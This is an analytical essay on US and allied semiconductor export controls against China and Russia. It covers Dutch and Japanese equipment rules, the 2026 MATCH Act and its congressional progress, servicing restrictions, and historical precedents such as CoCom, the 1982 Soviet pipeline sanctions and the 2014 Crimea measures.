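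Japan's revised control list took effect on 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch extension. It changed the technical limits of seven existing entries, apparently including the one for DUV lithography. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2024) explains that the ministry wanted a level playing field with other countries' controls. Japan also added quantum computers, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and the know-how to design and make chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer and more efficient type.

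Japan's next extension took effect on 28 May 2025 and went beyond chipmaking equipment. It added advanced chips, computers containing them, and software for designing advanced chips and their packaging, according to METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025). It also added equipment for upgrading lithography machines, tools for detecting defects, tools for measuring overlay, and software for optimising lithography patterns. The Dutch had started controlling all four of these eight weeks earlier, which again suggests that the governments were coordinating.

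### Where the match stops

By the end of 2025 the partners' biggest differences from the United States were in which buyers and activities they restricted.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Since October 2022 | Not in the national equipment rules | Since May 2025 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Listed machines, plus any item for an advanced chip factory in China | Listed machines | Listed machines |
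| Names China | Yes | No | No, but China gets fewer simplified licences |
| Named chip and AI companies | Yes, on the Entity List | None | None made public |
| Components | Includes parts for advanced factories and for Chinese equipment makers | Parts specially designed for listed machines | Mostly complete machines, plus lithography upgrades since May 2025 |
| Servicing | American companies and staff need a licence | No general control | No general control |
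| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial, with exceptions | Review of the buyer and intended use | No presumption of denial, as reported in 2023 |

The first three rows matter less than they might seem to, because the United States can restrict advanced chips through the foreign direct product rule, and Dutch or Japanese officials can refuse a licence to export to China under a rule that does not mention China. Dutch exporters must tell the authorities a machine's recipient and end user, so the government can also consider the individual factory.

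This works only for products on the list. Suppose a Chinese factory that makes 14-nanometre processors wants to buy a vacuum pump that no country lists. An American company would need a licence to sell it one because of the pump's destination, and BIS would probably refuse. A Japanese company could sell its own pump without a licence if the pump had few American parts. But if the Japanese company sent an American engineer to install it, the engineer would need a US licence.

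Japan has widened its controls on unlisted goods. Under METI's *「外国為替令等の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025), exporters need a licence for certain general-purpose goods that might help a buyer develop conventional weapons. The ministry can also require a licence for a sale to a trusted country if it suspects the goods will be sent on elsewhere. The changes took effect on 9 October 2025, according to METI's *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025). They may help prevent diversion, but they depend on a link with weapons, which the American rule on advanced chip factories does not require.

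The allies control servicing only in part. According to CSIS, they restrict technical services only when the services support weapons of mass destruction, and unlike Washington they do not put advanced chipmaking in that category. A Dutch engineer can therefore travel to China to repair a lithography machine without a licence for the work itself. Spare parts may need a licence if they are specific to a listed machine, and so may software or know-how for using the machine. With this kind of help, Chinese factories can continue for years to use machines that they bought before the controls. The MATCH Act's sponsors have tried to stop such help since 2026.

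CSIS argues that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain either partner's reluctance, since both countries restricted machines outside the international lists when they chose to. It does not settle whether American diplomacy or the partners' lack of political will was more to blame.

### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List and greatly expanded US control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The new version of the foreign direct product rule could apply to a machine from another country if it contained any US-origin chip, however cheap. The rule treated a chip as US-origin if a factory had used American machines to make it, which according to CSIS covers effectively every chip on earth. A toolmaker could therefore hardly avoid the rule by replacing its American suppliers.

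The department exempted countries that had similar controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. As with the exemption from the Russia controls, it left licensing to each exempt country's government.

Washington offered the exemption from the Russia controls during the talks before the invasion, but it announced the one for chipmaking equipment 787 days after the first chip rule, when Dutch and Japanese controls had been in force for more than a year. The later exemption could not have persuaded either government to adopt its original list. It may have given them a reason to keep their controls, since a government that repealed them could lose its exemption.

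The standard for exemption was also lower for chip equipment than it had been for the Russia controls. Taiwan had to extend its Russia controls to nearly the full American list before it became exempt. Japan and the Netherlands became exempt from the equipment rule without controls on named chip companies or servicing, and then had little to gain under the rule from closing those gaps. Washington might have got more by announcing the threat in October 2022 and making full alignment the condition, as it had with Russia. But that would have meant threatening the two governments whose help it needed most, over a trade far more valuable to them than their trade with Russia.

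Both governments extended their lists after December 2024. The Dutch additions took effect 120 days after the US rule and the Japanese ones after 177 days, much faster than in 2023. It is uncertain whether the two governments were responding to the rule. The Dutch government said it was updating its list in line with the latest technical knowledge, and METI cited only international cooperation and Japan's responsibilities as a country with advanced technology.

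### Counting the days

The table measures time from the US rule of 24 February 2022 for Russia and the US rule of 7 October 2022 for China. It shows steps separately because governments announced, published and applied their rules on different days.

| Target | Partner | Step | Date | Days after the US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | EU, including the Netherlands | Adopted | 25 February 2022 | 1 |
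| Russia | Japan | Announced | 25 February 2022 | 1 |
| Russia | South Korea | Announced | 28 February 2022 | 4 |
| Russia | United Kingdom | Legislated | 1 March 2022 | 5 |
| Russia | Singapore | Published details | 5 March 2022 | 9 |
| Russia | Taiwan | Published first list | 6 April 2022 | 41 |
| China | Netherlands | Announced | 8 March 2023 | 152 |
| China | Japan | Published draft | 31 March 2023 | 175 |
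| China | Japan | Issued final rule | 23 May 2023 | 228 |
| China | Netherlands | Published final rule | 30 June 2023 | 266 |
| China | Japan | In force | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| China | Netherlands | In force | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

Japan announced its controls on Russia after one day but took 175 days to publish even a draft of its controls on chipmaking equipment. Counting the month of talks before the invasion narrows the gap only slightly.

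More than half of the delay came after the three governments had reached a deal. They reportedly agreed by the end of January 2023, at most 116 days after the American rule. Japan then took at least 173 days to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands took at least 213. Japan used some of this time to collect public comments, and both countries gave companies about two months' notice of the final rules.

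Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. China's imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. The partners' controls did not apply to machines already in China, and Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep servicing them.

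## The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gaps in the Dutch and Japanese controls. The bill would give countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If a country did not, the US government would have to apply its own restrictions to that country's products. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include a version of the bill in the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it.

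### What allies would have to adopt

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House version on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets a timetable that starts on the day it becomes law:

1. Officials from the Commerce and State departments immediately open talks with every "allied supplier country", which means any country that makes the equipment in question and is not itself a target.
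2. Within 60 days they give Congress a list of the machines and Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
3. Within 90 days they tell Congress how the talks are going and which incentives might help.
4. By day 150 they either certify that all the supplier countries have adopted the controls or name those that have not.
5. If any country has not, they issue regulations that put its equipment under US control.

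The officials could extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking verifiable steps to comply and the secretaries of defence and energy agreed.

Allies would have to refuse all licences to sell the listed machines anywhere in China, not only to advanced factories. The same ban would apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The ban would cover at least every immersion DUV lithography machine, however large its overlay error, whereas the Dutch list stops at 2.40 nanometres. It would also cover everything that already needs an American licence for China, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked chips. Officials would then add any machine or component that no target country produced in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

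Allies would also have to cut off certain factories from nearly all supplies and from servicing. These include plants in China that make advanced chips, and any plant that has ever belonged to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or Hua Hong, the electronics company Huawei, or any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. The bill's preamble names 15 Chinese companies, ten of them equipment makers.

The MATCH Act would cover a plant that makes only old types of chip for washing machines if SMIC owned it. A Dutch company could not repair the plant's lithography machine. A Japanese company could not sell the plant a vacuum pump that is on no government's export control list if the pump contained a chip made with American technology. Japan currently allows such a sale without a licence.

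The countrywide ban would exempt factories in China that already belong to foreign companies such as Samsung. But the exemption mentions only exports, while the ban also covers servicing, so South Korea is unsure whether repairs would be allowed.

### The foreign direct product rule as a fallback

If an ally missed the deadline, Washington could control its equipment in two ways. It could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine with a test like the one in its December 2024 rule, under which a single chip made with American technology is enough. Or it could restrict the machine's American components. An American supplier of light sources, for example, might have to stop selling them to a toolmaker that put them in machines for China. The second method is easier to enforce because the supplier is in the United States.

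Read literally, the House text requires a US licence for all servicing at the covered factories unless every supplier country has complied. A Dutch toolmaker could therefore need a licence to repair a machine because Japan had missed the deadline, even if the Netherlands had met it.

Officials could lift the American controls once a country had adopted its own, but they would not be required to. If the country later weakened its controls, officials would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. The act would expire after five years.

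### The Senate version and the June amendment

Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. It has the same deadline as the other version but puts more weight on diplomacy. It describes an agreement, supported by "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable path to alignment. Before extending American controls to an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels, that the talks had failed, and that further delay would materially undermine national security. They would judge each country separately, so one ally's refusal would not affect another that had complied.

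The Senate version also defines more precisely when a machine is too widely available to be worth controlling. Chinese producers would have to be able to meet at least 75 per cent of demand in the target countries, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to consider the Chinese machine at least as good as the market leader's. For example, if Chinese companies could make 80 of the 100 etching machines the target countries buy each year, but a chipmaker in Taiwan would prefer the American model, the controls would still apply. Machines on the bill's minimum list would stay under control even if both conditions were met.

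Baumgartner softened the bill when he offered it as an amendment to the defence bill on 16 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gave allies 240 days and replaced the policy of denial with a presumption of denial. Servicing would need a licence, but officials would not have to refuse one. The amendment dropped the list of 15 companies and no longer singled out Huawei and Hua Hong, though it still covered all Chinese equipment makers. It also required officials to consult allies when choosing which machines to control.

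The June text was stricter in other respects. It would require officials to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, explaining the American rules and the penalties for breaking them. It would also bar officials from extending the deadline in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

Congressional negotiators have since changed the terms again. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), they returned to 150 days but kept the softer approach to servicing, under which companies such as ASML would need American permission.

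| | House, April | Senate, April | House amendment, June | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to covered factories | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Servicing at covered factories | Denial | Denial | Licence required | US permission required |
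| Chinese companies named in the preamble | 15 | 5 | None | Not reported |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years | Not reported |

The deadline matters because neither ally has introduced controls from scratch that quickly. After the American rule of October 2022, Japan took 289 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took 329. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline, even with a 90-day extension. Under the June amendment's maximum of 300 days, Japan would have finished 11 days early and the Netherlands 29 days late. They could probably act faster now because they can amend existing lists, but neither has ever adopted a general control on servicing. If President Trump signed the act on 20 December 2026, the 150 days would run out on 19 May 2027.

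### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text of the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It voted on 22 bills that day, most of them about export controls, and passed many unanimously. A bill to coordinate semiconductor supply chains with other countries passed by 44 votes to 0. Evidently no member objected to working with allies on chips, but some doubted the MATCH Act's approach.

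Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Congress has considered the MATCH Act alongside two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export.

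Support in Washington grew in November after reports linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The affair helped all three bills, although it had little to do with Dutch or Japanese exports, since Nvidia designs chips and does not make chipmaking equipment.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Politico, relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the full defence package could appear within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the package and the president would have to sign it. Lawmakers have removed such measures late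 in the process before. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's backing, successfully lobbied to keep another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence act.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors' main commercial argument is that American toolmakers should not lose sales to allied competitors that face looser rules. Both April versions call for "a level global playing field". If an advanced Chinese factory cannot buy an American machine but can buy an unlisted one from Japan's Tokyo Electron, the American company loses the sale and the factory still gets the equipment.

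Their other argument is about security. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without this equipment China cannot make its own chips and probably will not be able to for years. Baumgartner wanted the United States and its allies to "move in lockstep", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

The commercial argument is sound but incomplete, because levelling can also cost American companies money. The bill would require Washington to extend its own countrywide controls to any newly listed machine. An American company that still sells such machines to ordinary Chinese factories would lose those sales, just as its foreign competitors would lose theirs. To reassure the industry, the June amendment included a clause stating that nothing in it directed officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies' rules did not match in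 practice.

### Opposition in The Hague and Brussels

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and publicly objected to it in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the government was also worried about economic damage to ASML. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" on 27 November and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Nicole Maes, a member of the Dutch parliament, said the bill would be disastrous for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy.

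The Dutch took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them. Several ministers raised it with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who joined by video. Afterwards Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination through dialogue on an equal footing, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but it was relaying Politico's reporting.

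Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That may be true of smuggling, but the sponsors object mainly to sales and repairs that European law allows, which even perfect enforcement of the Dutch list would not stop.

Germany has its own industry to protect, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies. The June amendment directs officials to consider controlling components such as optics and lasers, so German suppliers could come under pressure directly as well as through ASML.

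ASML has the most to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the company's at-risk sales at up to $9 billion. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that limiting its sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster.

Japan has a similar stake because the bill would cover Tokyo Electron, but the open opposition in November and December came mainly from Europe. If Japan gave way and the Netherlands did not, the Senate version would exempt Japanese companies from the fallback controls. The Dutch would then lose their most important partner in resisting the bill.

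### The White House and China

The Trump administration has sent few clear signals about the MATCH Act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), but he was talking about Nvidia's chips, not chipmaking equipment. In early December, lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval of the chip measures, according to The Washington Sun.

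Without Congress, the administration could still do much of what the bill requires. The Biden administration created the exemptions for Dutch and Japanese equipment by regulation, and Trump's officials could withdraw them the same way. The MATCH Act would leave them little discretion over whether and when to do so, and would make the controls harder to trade away in negotiations with Beijing.

In July, China denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

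### Would an end to servicing stop Chinese factories?

The ban on new machines would leave those already in China running, which is why servicing has become so contentious. The drafters evidently realised that keeping foreign engineers out of China would not be enough, so the bill defines servicing very broadly. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote, and even passing on good maintenance practice.

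A lithography machine cannot run for long without maintenance, because parts wear out and its alignment drifts. But a Chinese factory that lost its foreign support would still have its own technicians, who could do routine maintenance, use stored parts and strip idle machines for more. Engineers who had worked for the toolmakers' Chinese branches could also take jobs at the factories, where American law would be hard to enforce against them. Output would probably fall gradually rather than stop suddenly, with more faulty chips and longer breakdowns.

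Spare parts are probably a tighter limit than skilled labour. A good local engineer may diagnose a failing lens or light source but cannot make a new one. The bill would also ban the supply of these parts to the covered factories. Those factories have a long warning, because Congress has debated the bill openly since April and allies would have at least another five months. In 2023 Chinese companies used a similar delay to stockpile whole machines, and parts are easier to store. Under the April and June texts, officials would have to report on steps against stockpiling only if they extended the deadline.

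American engineers have needed a licence to service advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, yet SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. This shows that a factory can keep operating without one country's support. It is weaker evidence that a factory could do without American, Dutch and Japanese support together, because the Dutch and Japanese companies kept servicing their own machines.

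Whether a cutoff would help or hurt China's toolmakers is harder to judge. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues that China's new immersion lithography machines are not ready for production and that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up their progress. Dassen predicts that restrictions will speed it up instead. He is defending ASML's sales, but he may still be right, because a factory that can no longer repair its Dutch machine has more reason to put up with a poor Chinese one. But China has had strong reasons to build its own machines since at least 2022, so a further ban may add little motivation while taking away help it still uses. If China's machines are as far from production as Chiu thinks, a cutoff would hurt China for some years before they could fill the gap.

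Chiu thinks existing American rules offer a way to respond. The June amendment repeatedly cites one that forbids people to service an item under US jurisdiction if they know it has been exported or used illegally. That rule could apply to machines that a Chinese company had moved to a forbidden factory, but not to a machine that ASML had sold lawfully and the buyer had used as agreed.

Under the softer terms reported in December, the MATCH Act's effect would depend on licensing. Washington could approve nearly every repair or almost none, and its licensing for companies on the Entity List has varied widely from one administration to the next. Even a generous policy would not resolve the Dutch objection, because ASML would still need a foreign government's permission to send its engineers to work.

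### Remote access and Pax Silica

Washington has needed less help from allies to control the use of its own chips. In November 2026 the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese AI companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia chips they could not import. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. It applies in third countries without their agreement. Because the most sought-after chips are American designs, Washington has much more control over them than over a Dutch lithography machine.

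The cooperative alternative to the MATCH Act is Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. The Netherlands attended the founding summit but did not sign there. The declaration is not binding and sets no deadline for export controls. Governments can therefore join without giving up any trade with China, which makes it a poor substitute for the specific restrictions in the MATCH Act.

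### The Russian bargain with a deadline

The MATCH Act uses the same basic threat as the 2022 Russia rule. If a government does not control its own companies' exports, Washington will do so through the foreign direct product rule.

In 2022 American officials made the offer privately, during weeks of talks in which allies could argue for exceptions. With the MATCH Act, Congress would write the demand into law before allies had agreed to it. This would make the threat more credible, because American officials negotiating with the Dutch could not simply drop it. It would also leave those officials less to bargain with, and an allied government that gave in would have to do so publicly, where its voters and Beijing could see.

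The MATCH Act would also set a higher standard. In 2022, a promise of similar controls was enough for some partners. Under the Act, allies would need controls in force with the same practical effect as the American ones. Officials would have to vouch for this to Congress and watch for any later weakening.

The offer to the Dutch and Japanese governments is also worse than the one in 2022, when an exemption freed allies from a new American rule. Both governments have been exempt from the American equipment rule since December 2024, in return for the controls they already apply, and the June amendment expressly mentions removing such exemptions. Allies would have to tighten their controls to keep an exemption they already have. The trade affected is also much more valuable than in 2022, and there is no invasion to justify the restrictions at home.

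If the Netherlands still refused, Washington would have to rely on ASML to obey American law against its own government's wishes, much as it relied on European companies in the 1982 pipeline dispute. ASML would probably comply, since it depends on American components and customers. But Dutch customs officers would have no duty to stop a shipment that Dutch law allowed, and the Dutch government would have less reason to help with the next set of controls.

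## Three earlier cases

The United States had asked its allies to restrict trade with Moscow or Beijing long before 2022. Three of those cases help separate conditions that coincided in 2022. In the 1950s the target was China, as with the chip controls, but Chinese troops were fighting American and allied soldiers in Korea. In 1982 Washington claimed control over goods made in Europe, as it did in 2022, but offered European governments no exemption. In 2014 Russia attacked Ukraine on a much smaller scale than in 2022. Other conditions differed too, so each case is only a rough test.

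### Stricter on China than on the Soviet Union

In November 1949 the United States and its allies formed CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and decided by consensus. It had no treaty because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. By 1957 it had 15 members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and 11 European countries.

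Members kept one list of the most sensitive goods, which they embargoed, a second of goods they sold in limited quantities, and a third of goods they only monitored, according to the Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*, a US government report on the second half of 1953.

The United States began tightening its controls on China when the Korean War broke out in June 1950, and went much further after Chinese troops joined the fighting. Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s* reports that from 3 December American companies needed a licence to export anything to China and in practice could not get one. In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended that all members stop sending China military materials. In 1952 CoCom's members approved a separate and much broader list for China, and a sister body called the China Committee, or ChinCom, took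 charge of it.

ChinCom's members embargoed everything on CoCom's three lists, plus the items on a "China Special List", a draft of which the CIA has released. A French company could therefore sell Moscow limited quantities of some products that it could not sell Beijing at all. Officials called this gap the China differential.

The allies still stopped well short of the American embargo. The Spectator (1953) explained that the United States considered itself at war with China, while Britain and most other members saw Korea as a local conflict. Britain had also recognised the new Chinese government. A British article from the 1950s, reprinted by the New Statesman (2026), called it inconsistent to recognise a government and then refuse it supplies for economic development.

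Japan accepted stricter limits than the Europeans. On 5 September 1952 it secretly agreed with Washington to embargo everything on the international lists and the American security lists, plus some other items. Its controls remained tighter than any except those of the United States, Canada, South Korea and the Nationalist government on Taiwan, according to *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Acheson, 1952). Japanese negotiators had insisted that such a deal made sense only if both governments sought the same controls in CoCom.

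Washington had a way to punish allies but rarely used it. The Battle Act of 1951 required the United States to end aid to any country that knowingly let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc, but the president could make exceptions unless the goods were arms or atomic materials. In August 1953 President Eisenhower let aid continue to Britain, France, Norway and West Germany. That December his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said aid to other countries gave the United States no right to "dictate their trade policies".

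The allies also had little trade to lose. In 1953 Britain exported $17.5 million of goods to China, West Germany $25 million and Japan $4.5 million. Hong Kong, then a British colony, exported $94.6 million worth, and Britain argued that the colony could not survive without trade with the mainland.

### How Britain ended the difference

The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953. The following year CoCom shortened its lists for the Soviet bloc but left the China controls in place, so the differential grew just as its original justification disappeared. Members then made increasing use of exceptions, as Kalijarvi (1957) warned his superiors in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*. The import figures below come from the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957).

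| Year | Exceptions to the China embargo | China's recorded imports from ChinCom countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $3 million | $80 million |
| 1955 | $10 million | $110 million |
| 1956 | $79 million | $202 million |

By 1956 the exceptions equalled nearly two-fifths of this trade. For most of them, the exporting country only had to tell the other members afterwards.

British officials argued that China could buy the same goods through Eastern Europe at little extra cost. According to Johnson, in *Telegram 1244 from Geneva*, Japan's ambassador complained to an American diplomat that West European competitors were selling restricted goods such as galvanised sheets to China through the Soviet bloc, while Japan was practically shut out.

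The CIA's own estimate partly supported the British. The agency estimated that reducing the China controls to the Soviet level would save China about $35 million a year in transport costs and in the higher prices it paid for smuggled or rerouted goods. That was roughly 9 per cent of China's recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. The stricter controls therefore modestly raised the cost of China's imports, much as the later controls on Russia did.

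In May 1957 ChinCom's members spent three weeks trying to save a common policy. France proposed ending the differential within a year. The United States offered to free many items if the others tightened controls on the rest. A small group of delegations then drafted a compromise. The United States and most other members supported it, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it.

On 30 May Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). He expected most member countries to follow, and Time reported that Norway did so almost at once. The United States kept its total embargo but did not retaliate. Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in the differential, and in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, the British prime minister thanked him for keeping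 things quiet.

This case has the same target as the chip controls and some of the same partners, including Japan and the Netherlands. It shows that these allies were once willing to treat China more harshly than the Soviet Union. But they were at war with China and traded little with it, and they still took more than a year after the American embargo to agree on a list. After 1953 the allies' support declined, although the target and the committee stayed the same. The war had ended and trade was recovering, and the case cannot show which of these changes mattered more.

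### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s West European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to their own countries. On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and, from 30 December, banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban stopped General Electric from exporting patented rotors for the compressors that European companies were to supply. France and West Germany reaffirmed that they would keep supplying equipment for the pipeline.

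American officials disagreed about whether to extend the ban to Europe. In February 1982 the State Department opposed applying it to foreign subsidiaries and licensees, partly because the department was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982).

On 18 June Reagan extended the ban anyway. It now covered equipment made abroad by subsidiaries of American companies and by foreign companies under American licences. In the statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the aim was still reconciliation in Poland, where little had changed since December.

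Under the June order, a Scottish company that built turbines under licence to an American design would violate American law by delivering them to Moscow. This was true even if the company had already contracted to sell them, needed no further parts from the United States and was breaking no British law. Washington could punish it by cutting off its access to American goods and technology.

The European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, otherwise one of Reagan's closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend" (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). France's foreign minister accused the United States of declaring economic warfare on its allies.

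The US Commerce Department issued orders denying export privileges to companies in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany. But it was already limiting the penalties by September, when equipment from the British company John Brown Engineering was loaded onto a Soviet freighter in Scotland, according to a news report preserved by Papers Past. Reagan also faced opposition at home, where the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote* covered an effort in the House of Representatives to overturn the policy.

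Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, 148 days after extending them. He said they were no longer necessary because the allies had agreed on stronger measures. Reporters asked whether he had "caved in", and one said the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing". Reagan denied it, but the Europeans had kept the contracts that the order was meant to stop. Lind and Mastanduno say the embargo left the Soviet Union almost unaffected.

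George Shultz, who had become secretary of state that summer, told the National Security Council on 9 November that the allies had carefully avoided discussing the pipeline sanctions during the talks that ended the dispute. This let them feel that they were not negotiating "under duress", according to minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. They could agree to study and tighten their trade policy towards Moscow only by leaving the American threat out of the talks.

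The 1982 order resembled the Russia controls of 2022 in its target, its main European partners and its claim of authority over foreign-made goods. But in 2022 American officials negotiated for weeks beforehand and exempted governments that promised similar controls. In 1982 Washington acted after the Europeans had refused, and European governments could not regain authority over their companies by adopting their own controls. Washington also asked the Europeans to break existing contracts for a project they wanted for their own energy supply.

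The trigger was also weaker, because although Soviet pressure on Poland was serious, Polish forces had carried out the crackdown and the Soviet army had not invaded. The pipeline case therefore cannot prove that an exemption would have won the Europeans over, but it shows that American jurisdiction over a company may achieve little if the company's own government tells it to deliver. The chip controls rely on different leverage, the chip industry's dependence on American technology.

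### Crimea in 2014

Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014, after its troops seized the peninsula with little fighting. The United States stopped issuing export licences for Russia that month. On 28 April it announced it would refuse licences for high-technology goods that could help the Russian military. The EU began with travel bans and asset freezes against individuals. Its leaders asked officials to prepare broader economic measures but did not adopt them that spring, even as fighting spread in eastern Ukraine.

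On 17 July a Russian-made missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed forces brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which had left Amsterdam. It killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. The EU published its main economic sanctions on 31 July, 135 days after the annexation but only 14 days after the crash. They consisted of:

- an arms embargo;
- a ban on dual-use goods for military purposes or military buyers;
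- a licence requirement for certain oil equipment, which governments had to refuse for deep-water, Arctic and shale oil projects;
- limits on lending to large Russian state banks.

The United States issued its own rule on equipment for such projects on 6 August, six days after the EU. The EU was therefore not late relative to the United States, but both had taken more than four months to agree on a response to the annexation.

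The measures spared most trade. Civilian buyers in Russia could still import ordinary chips, computers and machine tools. The EU did not restrict equipment for conventional oil production or for gas, on which many of its members depended. It also let companies carry out arms contracts signed before August. France was building two helicopter carriers for Russia under one such contract and did not cancel the sale until 2015, after months of pressure from its allies. In September the EU banned dual-use sales to nine mixed civilian and military companies, but made exceptions for the space industry, civil aviation and the safety of nuclear plants.

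Japan did less. It suspended talks with Russia on visas and investment, then froze the assets of some people involved in the annexation. In late September, six months after the annexation, it tightened its checks on arms-related exports and barred several Russian banks from raising money in Japan. It did not match the Western restrictions on oil equipment. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was courting President Putin in the hope of recovering islands the Soviet Union had taken in 1945.

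South Korea did not join the sanctions. Its president, Park Geun-hye, wanted rail and energy links with Russia through North Korea, and Seoul valued Moscow's influence over Pyongyang. Eight years later, South Korea announced its first export controls on Russia within four days of the invasion.

Russia was the target in both 2014 and 2022, and most of the partners were the same. Europe had somewhat more to lose in 2014, because its exports to Russia were larger in 2013 than in 2021. But the 2014 attack was smaller and Russia denied much of its part in it, which gave reluctant governments a reason to wait. The United States also did not apply a foreign direct product rule to Russia in 2014, so companies whose governments stayed out did not face the country-wide American controls they would have faced in 2022.

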